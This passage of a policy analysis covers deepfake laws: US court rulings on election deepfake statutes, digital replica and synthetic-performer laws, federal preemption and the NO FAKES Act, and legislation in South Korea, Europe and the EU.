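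1. The law singled out speech by topic (candidates and elections), by viewpoint (it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that helped) and by speaker (candidates and broadcasters got easier terms). Any of these calls for strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.
2. The law did not fit the old exceptions for defamation and fraud. Those require real injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it let people sue who had suffered none.
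3. California did have a compelling interest in honest elections. The judge accepted evidence that deepfakes can mislead voters, including the New Hampshire robocall.
4. The state had not shown that gentler methods would fail. It could have relied on defamation law, on fact-checking, or on a narrower ban covering lies about when and how to vote.
5. The label for satire had to be so large that it could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".
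6. The law was too vague. Whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it, and the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

Stage four, whether corrections work, is the most important. California's expert argued that a false video spreads too fast for a correction to catch up, which is the main reason to want a law. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowd-sourced notes on X as a remedy already in wide use. Mendez put the burden of proof on the state, as strict scrutiny requires, and found that the state had not met it. A state with better evidence that corrections fail might do better on that point, but it would still have to deal with the viewpoint problem.

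Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and to take reports from users. X and the video site Rumble argued that Section 230 barred states from imposing these requirements. Mendez agreed, and his judgment of August 20, 2025, reproduced by Ballotpedia, did not decide their free speech claims.

The order on AB 2839 bars California from enforcing the law against the named plaintiffs only, and the order on AB 2655 protects only X and Rumble. The reasoning would apply to other satirists and platforms, but they would have to go to court to get the same protection. California appealed on September 19, 2025. In March 2026, the opposing side filed a brief defending the Section 230 ruling and asking the appeals court to find AB 2655 unconstitutional as well. Ballotpedia's newsletter still listed the case as on appeal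 in July 2026.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

The Hawaii case matters more for other states because Hawaii's law required labels. Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive election media unless a disclaimer appeared throughout the video in letters at least as large as any other text. Altered media also had to cite the original source. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post AI images mocking Governor Josh Green and refused to label them.

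Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for O'Brien and the Babylon Bee in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was next due to apply. She found that they did not have to wait for a prosecution to sue, because the threat of one was already making them censor themselves. Like Mendez, she held that the law discriminated by content and speaker and was therefore presumptively invalid, according to The Washington Times (2026). She blocked it permanently, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026).

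Some label laws probably stand a better chance in court than Hawaii's. Act 191 applied to ordinary people as well as campaigns, carried criminal penalties and was in force for about nine months of every election year. A rule like California's AB 2355, which applies to political committees, resembles the sponsor disclosures that courts have long accepted in campaign ads. Mendez rejected that comparison for a label on satire, but no court has yet ruled on a label requirement confined to committees' own ads.

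Minnesota's ban has survived, though no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls also sued there in September 2024, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video. In January 2025 the trial judge found that Kohls could not sue, because the law covers only media that a reasonable person would take as real, and his videos were labeled "parody". Franson could sue, but the judge refused to block the law on an emergency basis because she had voted for it and waited 16 months after it passed to challenge it. The appeals court agreed on February 9, 2026, in an opinion quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), and left the constitutional question to the trial court.

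Kohls could challenge California's law because the state had conceded that a voter might take his video for real. He could not challenge Minnesota's law over the same video because the parody label meant the law did not cover him. A narrowly written ban is harder to challenge because fewer people can show that it threatens them.

In the Minnesota case, the state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, an expert on deception, arguing that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a nonexistent article because Hancock had used ChatGPT and missed the error. The judge excluded the whole declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

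X filed its own suit against Minnesota in 2025. In December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the Section 230 claim for lack of standing. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes with the intent to sway an election, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes the judge's finding that X is "agnostic" about its users' motives. X's free speech claims are still undecided. After the appeals court refused to rehear Kohls and Franson's case, the trial court held it for possible coordination with X's suit.

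### Whether the rulings changed what states did

The first injunction came in October 2024. Among states without an election deepfake law, the share that adopted one fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, while the equivalent share for laws on sexual deepfakes, which faced no such ruling, rose from 53 to 78 percent. The injunction may have discouraged legislators, but the presidential election had also passed and the most eager states had already acted. Adoptions did not slow further after the two California judgments of August 2025 or the Hawaii ruling, since five of the remaining 22 states adopted laws in the first half of 2026. If the courts had an effect on the pace, it was small.

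The shift from bans to labels began before the court rulings, so they did not cause it. Texas and Minnesota, two of the first five states, had passed bans. All fifteen of the new states that R Street classified in 2024 chose labels, and all but one of them acted before the injunction. R Street thinks the likely reason was concern about constitutionality. Of the twelve states that followed in 2025 and 2026, ten chose labels, Maryland chose a ban, and Pennsylvania passed a general forgery law.

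Legal risk did shape individual decisions. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed an election deepfake bill in June 2024, months before any injunction, saying the law was "far from settled", StateScoop reported. The law was no more settled two years later, yet Louisiana adopted a label rule. Vermont's legislature also passed a label rule, which became law in March 2026, even though the bill's papers included a copy, filed that January, of Mendez's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

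Maryland is the strongest evidence against the view that court rulings deterred legislators, because it enacted a ban in May 2026, after California and Hawaii had both lost in court. Its ban is narrower than California's. It requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, an intent such as influencing a vote, and actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. Mendez had suggested limiting the California law to harms of that kind. But Maryland's law doesn't define the harm, and vagueness was one of the reasons California lost.

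### Massachusetts

Massachusetts is the only state to have adopted an election deepfake law and let it lapse. The Senate attached the provision to a larger bill in 2024, and the bill became law on November 20, two weeks after the presidential election. The provision expired on February 1, 2025, without ever covering a general election. An expiration date that early makes sense only if the drafters expected the bill to pass before November.

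Legislators tried again in March 2025 with separate bills. In February 2026 the House passed two of them almost unanimously. One would ban maliciously deceptive media within 90 days of an election, and the other would require labels on political ads made with AI. Curi and Deehan reported in late August that both were still in the Senate and would probably not become law before the November election. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, so party conflict can't explain the delay.

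A Republican running for governor of Massachusetts posted an Instagram ad with an AI copy of Governor Maura Healey's voice. This gave state senators a local example with a Democratic victim, but the election deepfake bills still did not advance. The ChoicePoint data breach had been enough to set off a rush of state laws, but its victims were ordinary people. A deepfake of a politician gives voters less reason to complain to their legislators.

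### The 2026 campaign

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 midterm ads created or enhanced with AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. Those undisclosed ads include harmless uses of AI and ads in states or races that no law covers, so the figure doesn't measure lawbreaking.

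Some election deepfakes depicted political opponents. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) describes fake videos showing Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. Kentucky had passed its label law the year before. In Louisiana, unlabeled videos of candidates in invented scenes circulated late in the Republican primary for the Senate. AAF Shreveport-Bossier, a local advertising trade group, says the backlash produced the state's label law. But the bill dates from February, before the late stage of the campaign, so the videos can at most have helped it pass. The law also excludes federal candidates, so it would not have applied to these videos.

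News accounts of the campaign through early October describe many such ads but no fine, prosecution or court order under an election deepfake law. Bloomberg Law reported in February that Minnesota could still enforce its ban (*Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The lack of cases could mean that the laws deter the worst ads, that prosecutors avoid disputes between candidates, or that most deepfakes fall outside the laws' terms, as the Louisiana videos did.

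## Voice and likeness laws, and attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Two other kinds of deepfake law are still early in their spread. Nine states have passed laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. Two states require advertisers to label AI-generated performers. Unlike laws on sexual and election deepfakes, which mainly protect people's dignity and voters' judgment, these laws also protect incomes, so unions, record labels and advertisers have taken a close interest in them. Congress could stop either kind from spreading further, and its members have proposed several ways to do so since 2025.

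### Digital replica laws

Tennessee passed the first of the current digital replica laws in 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act gives people a right over their voice and likeness, and lets them sue anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), one section is meant to protect record labels that have contracts with artists. A label that pays for the exclusive right to record a singer loses money if anyone can release new songs in that singer's voice.

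In August 2026 the legal blog Byte Back (2026) counted eight states with laws on AI-generated replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Hawaii is a ninth, since its governor signed a law in July that lets people sue over unauthorized realistic AI imitations (Maui News, *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'*, 2026). Victims can seek a court order, punitive damages and up to $25,000 for each piece of content.

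These nine laws have less in common than the laws in any earlier wave. Some mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable person. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, a law firm's survey, describes several states extending an existing right of publicity (the right to control the use of one's name and likeness) to AI copies, and others regulating the contracts under which a performer lets a company make a replica. A tracker that counted only laws like Tennessee's, which covers toolmakers as well as people who misuse the tools, would probably count far fewer than nine.

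Since Tennessee passed its law, a state without a digital replica law has had a 5 or 6 percent chance of adopting one each year, about the average that DellaVigna and Kim found for recent state laws. Nine states now have replica laws, more than had adopted either of the other kinds of deepfake law at the same stage. By the end of 2021, the third year for those laws, five states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and two had laws on election deepfakes. But replica laws started in 2024, when legislators everywhere were already discussing deepfakes, so they did not go through the early years when the subject got little attention. Republicans fully controlled four of the nine states when they acted and Democrats fully controlled the other five, so there is no sign that adoption is limited to one party.

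All 50 states recognize some form of the right of publicity, according to Byte Back. So far, that right hasn't helped voice and likeness laws spread quickly, as old intimate-image statutes did for laws on sexual deepfakes. This is perhaps because it comes partly from court decisions, which leave a legislature no definition to amend. Some victims can also sue already, which makes a new law less urgent. And legislators may be waiting for Congress, which has been discussing a federal version since 2023.

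### Labels for performers who do not exist

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill S.8420A in December 2025. Under the law, an advertisement must conspicuously disclose that it includes a "synthetic performer", meaning a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognizable as any real one. The requirement was in force by June 9, 2026, when the Associated Press published *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026).

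Under that definition, a synthetic performer is not a deepfake of a real person. Replica laws deal with advertisers that copy a real actor without consent. Inventing a performer requires nobody's consent, but a human actor may lose a job as a result. That helps explain why SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters, supports both kinds of law.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 1050, in September 2026. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA backed it and the advertising industry opposed it, arguing that it burdens ordinary commercial speech. SB 1050 generally covers AI-generated voices as well as figures. New York's law covers only visual or audiovisual performances, so a radio ad read by an invented voice appears to need a label only in California.

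Newsom presented the law as a way to protect workers, but the statute's stated reason for the label is that it is necessary to prevent deceptive advertising. That reason is more useful in court, because judges usually let states require factual disclosures that keep ads from misleading people. An advertiser could respond that an invented face doesn't mislead anyone about the product.

Two adoptions in ten months are too few to support a forecast, and these two states are unusual. Both have large entertainment and advertising industries, and a performers' union has far less influence in most other legislatures. Other states may also see little need to act. A company running one ad nationwide has to label it for New York and California, and it is simplest to run the labeled version everywhere. Viewers in Ohio would then see the label without a state law, whereas after the ChoicePoint breach,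 people outside California lacked a protection that Californians had.

### The ten-year moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Congress considered stopping all of these waves of state legislation at once. An early version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's main budget bill, would have barred states from regulating AI models for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

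That vote understates support for the idea, because senators had also discussed a softer version. Ballotpedia quotes a proposed amendment, later withdrawn, that would have exempted "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Judges would have had to decide which deepfake laws were "generally applicable". A state that had added altered images to an old intimate-image law could have argued that its statute covered real and fake pictures alike. Election deepfake laws usually single out synthetic media, and elections were not among the subjects the amendment listed.

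A ban on new laws from July 2025 would have stopped only three more states from adopting a law on sexual deepfakes and five from adopting one on election deepfakes, but it would have prevented both synthetic performer laws. A moratorium on new laws therefore holds back the newest waves most. Loeb & Loeb describe this moratorium as also suspending existing laws, in which case it could have affected the older waves too.

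President Trump tried a different approach in December 2025 with an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. The order directs the attorney general and federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that federal law may already displace. It also directs agencies to consider withholding discretionary funds from states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy and to draft recommendations for a single federal standard.

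An executive order can't void a state statute; only Congress, the courts or the state itself can. Loeb & Loeb's lawyers think the order could still discourage legislators, and federal money has influenced states before. But the order has had no visible effect on deepfake laws. New York adopted its performer label in the same month as the order, and in the first seven months of 2026 states kept adopting laws on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and digital replicas. The administration may not have meant to stop such laws. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade group, notes in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) that the White House's legislative framework for AI supports federal protection of voices and likenesses.

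### The preemption drafts of 2026

In 2026, members of Congress again proposed preempting state AI laws, but with narrower limits on states or more offered in return. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

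This draft would leave most deepfake laws alone. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Laws against posting fake nude pictures or running unlabeled campaign ads concern what people do with a finished model. The draft would threaten the few laws that put duties on developers, such as Arkansas's 2025 law on image generators.

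A Senate draft that Reuters reported in September goes further. It would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override covered all state AI laws, deepfake laws would need an exemption to survive.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has been working with the White House on her own package. Her spokesperson told Roll Call in June that it would preempt state laws only on certain AI and child safety subjects. In return, it would include the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a federal digital replica law.

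None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. The drafts show that since the moratorium failed, supporters of preemption have begun offering federal rules in exchange, as they did with CAN-SPAM in 2003.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act (short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) is the federal bill on digital replicas that is furthest along. Its current version is the fourth in about three years, after a 2023 draft and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026.

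The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, gives everyone a property right over the use of their voice and visual likeness in a digital replica. People may license the right for up to ten years at a time but cannot sell it while alive. Their heirs keep it for ten years after death, and for up to 70 years if they go on using it publicly. The right holder can sue people who knowingly distribute an unauthorized replica, and companies whose products are mainly for copying specific people without permission. As in Tennessee, a record label with an exclusive contract can sue too.

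Under the bill, a platform that promptly removes a replica after a valid notice would not be liable. Otherwise, it would owe $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and up to $750,000 if it hadn't. The bill would count as intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from these claims.

Unlike most election deepfake laws, the bill does not treat a label as a defense, so a labeled fake of a singer would still violate the singer's right. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, with limits, but these exemptions do not cover sexually explicit replicas.

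The preemption clause would affect state laws differently depending on their subject and date:

| State law | What NO FAKES would do to it |
|---|---|
| Replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025, such as the ELVIS Act | Leave them in place |
| Later replica laws, such as Hawaii's | Displace claims over replicas "in an expressive work" |
| Laws specifically on sexually explicit or election replicas | Leave them in place, whatever their date |
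| Labels for synthetic performers | Probably leave them in place |

The cutoff date may be deliberate, since most laws that California passed in 2024 took effect the day before it. The last row, New York's label law, is less certain. Byte Back calls it a close question because the law came after the cutoff. Based on the definitions, it would probably survive, since the federal bill covers only replicas of identifiable people and New York's law covers only performers who are not identifiable.

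*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists the preemption of future state laws on digital replicas among the bill's main effects. The preemption clause applies only to expressive works, a term the bill does not define. Songs and films surely qualify, but a cloned voice in a phone scam probably does not, so states could keep passing laws about scams. If the bill passed, states would have little reason to enact more general laws like Tennessee's, because their residents would have a federal right anyway. The number of states with such laws would probably stop at about nine.

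The bill's supporters include the record labels, SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and TikTok. It would give platforms a single removal procedure and protect them from liability if they follow it. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material and that the bill does not deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised. Both complaints have some basis. Leaving up a disputed video could cost a platform $25,000 or more, while taking it down costs almost nothing. The exceptions for state laws make the bill easier for states to accept but leave a patchwork of laws in place.

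In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The sponsors answer with a counter-notice procedure for people who think a platform wrongly removed their work and a $25,000 penalty for knowingly false notices. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the platform must restore the material if nobody sues within 14 days. In the version introduced in May, however, the platform may choose whether to restore it, and the person objecting needs a notary to witness their signature, so someone who made a parody for fun might well give up.

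Four senators on the committee, Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, voiced reservations, mostly about free speech. On September 30 Cruz, who also chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked on his own a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill appears to be NO FAKES, since the Senate had already passed DEFIANCE, the other bill on lawsuits over deepfakes. One senator can block a bill alone only when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a vote, so NO FAKES could still pass in a regular vote. That would take floor time, though, and the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June.

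### Predicting which state policies become federal

*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states. Of these, 81 later became national through an act of Congress, a court ruling or an executive order.

They first tried to predict which policies would become national, using a statistical model and 40 yes-or-no facts about each policy. These included its subject, the era of the first law, the region where it began, and whether the first state was among the richest, most urban or most liberal. They trained the model on three-quarters of the policies, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. It was right 57 percent of the time. Guessing that no policy would become national is right 52 percent of the time, so the 40 facts added only about eight correct answers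 out of 170. A more flexible model did no better.

Part of even that small gain may come from the way Congress bundled state health policies into two large laws. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national, five through the Affordable Care Act and four through a single 1996 law. NO FAKES could become law the same way, as part of Blackburn's preemption package, and nothing about the ELVIS Act would have predicted that.

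Connor and Clauset next asked how many states adopt a policy before the federal government acts. The average was 24.8, but the numbers were spread almost evenly from 1 to 49. Nearly as many policies fell below 13 or above 37 as fell in between. The average therefore gives little support to the old rule of thumb that Washington acts once about half the states have. None of the 40 facts improved the predictions, and guessing about 25 every time beat every model. It would be quite ordinary for Congress to pass NO FAKES after nine states had adopted similar laws.

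Their last model forecasts the year of federal action. It fits an S-curve to the dates of the early adoptions, then calculates when the curve crosses a threshold drawn at random from the 81 historical ones. Repeating this many times, with the adoption dates slightly varied, produces a range of years.

| Policy | States used | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | First 5 | 39% chance of 2013–17 | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 |
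| Same-sex marriage | First 10 | 44% chance of 2013–17 | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 |
| Limits on medicines used to make methamphetamine | First 5 | 39% chance of 2004–08 | Act of Congress, 2006 |
| Limits on medicines used to make methamphetamine | First 10 | 26% chance of 2004–08 | Act of Congress, 2006 |
| Recreational marijuana | First 9 | Median 2023 | No national legalization |
| "Stand your ground" laws | All 25 | Median 2023 | No national law |

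More data made the methamphetamine forecast worse, because the first ten adoptions showed no sign of the rush in 2005, when 15 more states acted. A forecast based on the first ten adoptions of a deepfake law would have had the same problem.

The model left more than a quarter of its probability for dates after 2028 in both cases, so the two misses don't refute it, but they do point to a flaw in its design. Every S-curve in the model eventually crosses its threshold, so the model cannot forecast that the federal government will never act, which was the outcome for 89 of the 170 policies. Multiplying the 50 percent chance of action by 2023 by the 48 percent share of policies that become national would have given a fairer forecast for marijuana, about 24 percent.

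The model also leaves out public opinion and the president's position, as Connor and Clauset acknowledge. It treats any federal action as the end of the state wave, but a federal law can leave state laws in place, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. For digital replicas, the wording of the preemption clause matters more than how many states pass laws before Congress acts.

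## Deepfake laws outside the United States

Laws probably spread more slowly and less evenly between countries than between American states, which share a constitution, a national press and roughly the same legislative calendar. The European Union (EU) is an exception, because one EU law can require 27 countries to act by the same date.

### One country at a time

In March 2020, the year after Virginia and California passed deepfake laws, South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to share sexually explicit deepfakes, or to make them with the intent to share them. In August 2024 Koreans learned that students were trading fake nude pictures of classmates and teachers in Telegram chat groups. By the end of September the legislature had also made it a crime to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes.

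| Year | Country | What the law punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | South Korea | Sharing, and making with intent to share |
| 2023 | England and Wales | Sharing with anyone |
| 2024 | France | Sharing with anyone |
| 2024 | Australia | Sharing, with up to seven years in prison if the sharer also made the image |
| 2024 | South Korea | Also possessing or watching |
| 2025 | England and Wales | Also making |
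| 2025 | Italy | Sharing any AI fake that could deceive people, if it causes "unjust harm" |

Much of the table comes from *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Fedorczyk's comparison of criminal laws. Fedorczyk picked France, the Netherlands, Australia, and England and Wales because their laws are strong enough to be models. The table therefore has the pro-innovation bias that Mallinson and Jansa warn of, and it can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of adoption.

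The table omits the Netherlands because courts there applied existing law to deepfakes before the legislature acted, and tracking only new statutes would miss such rulings. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled that a deepfake video fell under the existing offense of making sexual images of people without their knowledge or consent. It sentenced the man who made and distributed the video to 180 hours of community service.

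As in the United States, the first laws were narrow and legislatures later widened them, usually to cover making deepfakes as well as sharing them. The Australian, French, Dutch and English sharing offenses do not require proof of harm, while most of the American intimate-image statutes that Foley studied require intent to harm.

We cannot tell from the dates whether these countries copied one another, but arguments made in one country did reach others. Clare McGlynn, a law professor in England, argued in an April 2024 article that making a sexual deepfake should be a crime even if nobody shares it. That July, McGlynn and a co-author submitted evidence on Australia's bill. Australia still chose not to criminalize making a sexual deepfake without sharing it, but England and Wales made that a crime in 2025.

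### Denmark's slipping date

Denmark's government has proposed something closer to the American digital replica laws. Under its bill, people would need consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's face, voice or other personal features. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Satire and parody would be exempt. IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, says the exemption would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

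Denmark's bill relies on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content. Content can count as illegal under the Act because it breaks the law of a single member country. Once Denmark makes unauthorized imitations unlawful, a Dane could therefore use the EU procedure to report one to a platform based elsewhere.

News stories about Denmark's planned deepfake law could easily lead a tracker to list the country too early. A draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) gave March 31, 2026, as the starting date, and a later version gave July 1. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government did not introduce the bill in parliament until October 8, 2026. At that point the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according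 to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). A tracker can avoid this error by counting a law as adopted on the date it is signed.

### Labels in China and the EU

China has required labels on deepfakes since January 2023. Since September 2025, it has also required AI-generated content in general to carry a visible label and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has similarly required people who publish deepfakes to label them, and AI-made content to carry marks that software can detect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers whose systems were already on sale by then had until December 2 to add the marks (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

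China's rules took effect first, but the European Commission had proposed its labeling requirement for deepfakes in April 2021, before China's regulator issued any of these rules. Either could have learned from the other, or both could have independently chosen the most obvious remedy.

The EU's rule requires labels on deepfakes about any subject all year, while most American election deepfake laws require them only for political content and often only near an election. For evidently satirical or artistic works, the EU requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. This is less strict than the satire label required by the California law that Judge Mendez struck down.

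### A directive with a deadline

The EU addressed sexual deepfakes in a wider directive on violence against women. A directive sets a result that member countries must achieve by a deadline, and each national parliament writes its own law to achieve it, a step called transposition. The EU's other main kind of law, a regulation, applies directly in every member country from a set date. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022. The EU signed it on May 14, 2024, and countries have until June 14, 2027, to transpose it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1385*.

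The directive binds 26 of the EU's 27 members because Denmark has an opt-out from EU measures on justice. Van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) note this opt-out in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, which concerns a different directive.

Article 5 of the directive requires these countries to punish anyone who makes or alters an image so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent. This applies only if the conduct is likely to cause the person serious harm. They must also punish anyone who threatens to do this in order to coerce someone.

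Fedorczyk objects that the directive leaves out much of the abuse. The required offense does not cover making an image and keeping it, and it probably does not cover sending the image to one friend, because a friend is not "the public". It may also not cover reposting a deepfake that another person made, since the clause on fakes applies to people who make an image "and subsequently" publish it. Fedorczyk would fix this by reading a neighboring clause on real intimate images as covering fakes too. Countries may well differ, because the wording is unclear and they are free to go further than the directive. Some will probably adopt the minimum, while others punish making or possessing deepfakes.

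### Why a deadline produces a step

In Gray's formula, a government becomes more likely to act as more of the governments around it act. Under an EU directive, the likelihood depends on the deadline instead. Before the deadline, a government with a crowded agenda loses little by waiting. After it, the European Commission can send a letter of formal notice and then take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. Adoptions should therefore cluster around and just after the deadline, and a graph of total adoptions should look like a step.

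Copying alone would be much slower. Suppose two countries had the law in 2024, the ceiling is 26, and b is 0.02, which is higher than for any of Gray's twelve laws. The formula then gives about six countries in 2027 and nine in 2028, and does not reach 21 until 2032.

EU members don't all adopt a directive at once, because some governments miss the deadline. Four months after the deadline for a directive on financial markets, 18 of the 27 members had fully transposed it into national law (European Commission, *Transposition status*, 2026). The count was 21 after eleven months for a directive on access to company information (European Commission, *Transposition status*, 2026), and 25 after about a year for a change to accounting rules (European Commission, *Transposition status*, 2025).

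If countries treat the directive on violence against women the same way, about 17 of the 26 will have transposed it by October 2027 and 20 to 24 by the summer of 2028. That may be optimistic, because the finance directives are technical, while this one requires countries to create new crimes, among other things. The directive against lawsuits meant to silence critics, which also concerns justice, fared worse than the finance directives. Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive* reports a letter in which press law groups called countries' progress "alarming and incomplete". EUAA's *EU Commission takes action to ensure transposition of Reception Conditions Directive 2024/1346*, a page from the EU's asylum agency, lists all 27 members as having missed a deadline, which would be worse still. But the list may be a clerical error, since the page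 first refers to "several" countries and the list includes Denmark, whose opt-out should have exempted it.

The same countries tend to be late in transposing directives. Nine members had not fully transposed the financial markets directive, and six had not fully transposed the one on company information. Five were on both lists: France, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. Two random lists of these lengths would share about two countries on average, and would share five or more less than one time in 100. Gray found little such consistency among American states across subjects. However, both directives concern finance, so the same few ministries may have caused both delays.

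### How many countries have complied

The directive's deadline is still six months away, so no country is late and there is no official tally of compliance. According to Fedorczyk, deepfake laws in France and the Netherlands already go further than the directive requires. Italy may have to widen its 2025 law, which applies only if the fake could deceive people and causes harm. Under the directive, it is enough that serious harm is likely.

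Germany's parliament has yet to pass a bill that would penalize sexualized deepfakes. The cabinet approved it on October 7, 2026, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kabinett beschließt Strafen für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). Köver (2026) writes in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had by then added offenses for fake accounts and for viewing videos of rape, as well as a right to have criminal content deleted.

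Many EU member states can build on older laws, though the number depends on which laws count. Fedorczyk writes that almost all member states punish sharing real intimate images without consent. *Legal Protection of Revenge and Deepfake Porn Victims in the European Union* compared nine of them and found that only three had a separate revenge porn offense. The other six may use general privacy or harassment laws, or may have passed specific laws since.

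### The ban on undressing apps

An EU regulation can add many countries to the adoption count at once. The AI Act now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans took effect across the EU on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

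The ban took little more than a year from proposal to application. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission proposed the package that contains it on November 19, 2025, mainly to simplify and delay other AI rules. Grok's sexualized images caused an uproar a few weeks later. Negotiators agreed on the package on May 7, 2026, the same day that Minnesota enacted its own ban on such services. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU ban to the Grok scandal. The scandal could lead to a ban quickly because lawmakers were already considering a bill.

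The law had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but anyone who measures a law by its adoption date should expect a similar gap between adoption and effect.

### Breach notification in Europe

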